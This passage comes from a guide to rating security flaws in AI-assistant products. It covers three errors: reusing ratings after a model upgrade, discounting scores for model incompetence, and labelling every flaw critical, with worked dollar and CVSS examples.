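One mistake is to keep using the old model's rating after an upgrade. The usual sign is a record that has no date or model name, or that names a model the product no longer runs. In the worked revision, an operator making this mistake would keep planning for losses of $3,000 per attempt when they could be $18,000. The old rating can also be too high, so that the operator wastes effort on a flaw the new model mostly resists. The operator should treat the old rating as out of date until it has repeated the tests.

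Another mistake is to lower a score because the model is incompetent. As a reason for a low score, "the assistant can't send mail to strangers" describes a control, but "the assistant never found the right files" describes a failure by the model. To tell whether a score depends on the model's incompetence, the rater can rescore the flaw as if the model were perfectly skilled but had the same permissions. If the score rises, the operator can still use the lower one to decide what to fix this week, as long as the record says it expires when the model next changes.

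Raters can also go too far the other way and call every flaw critical because the model is strong. The scores then bunch together near the top, and a flaw keeps its rating even after the operator withdraws the permissions that made it dangerous. The mail summariser is a counterexample, since its CVSS score was 5.3 with both the weak and the strong model. Rating everything as critical also delays urgent repairs. If a team fixes five flaws a week and has 40 critical ones in no particular order, the one that attackers are exploiting will wait about four weeks on average.
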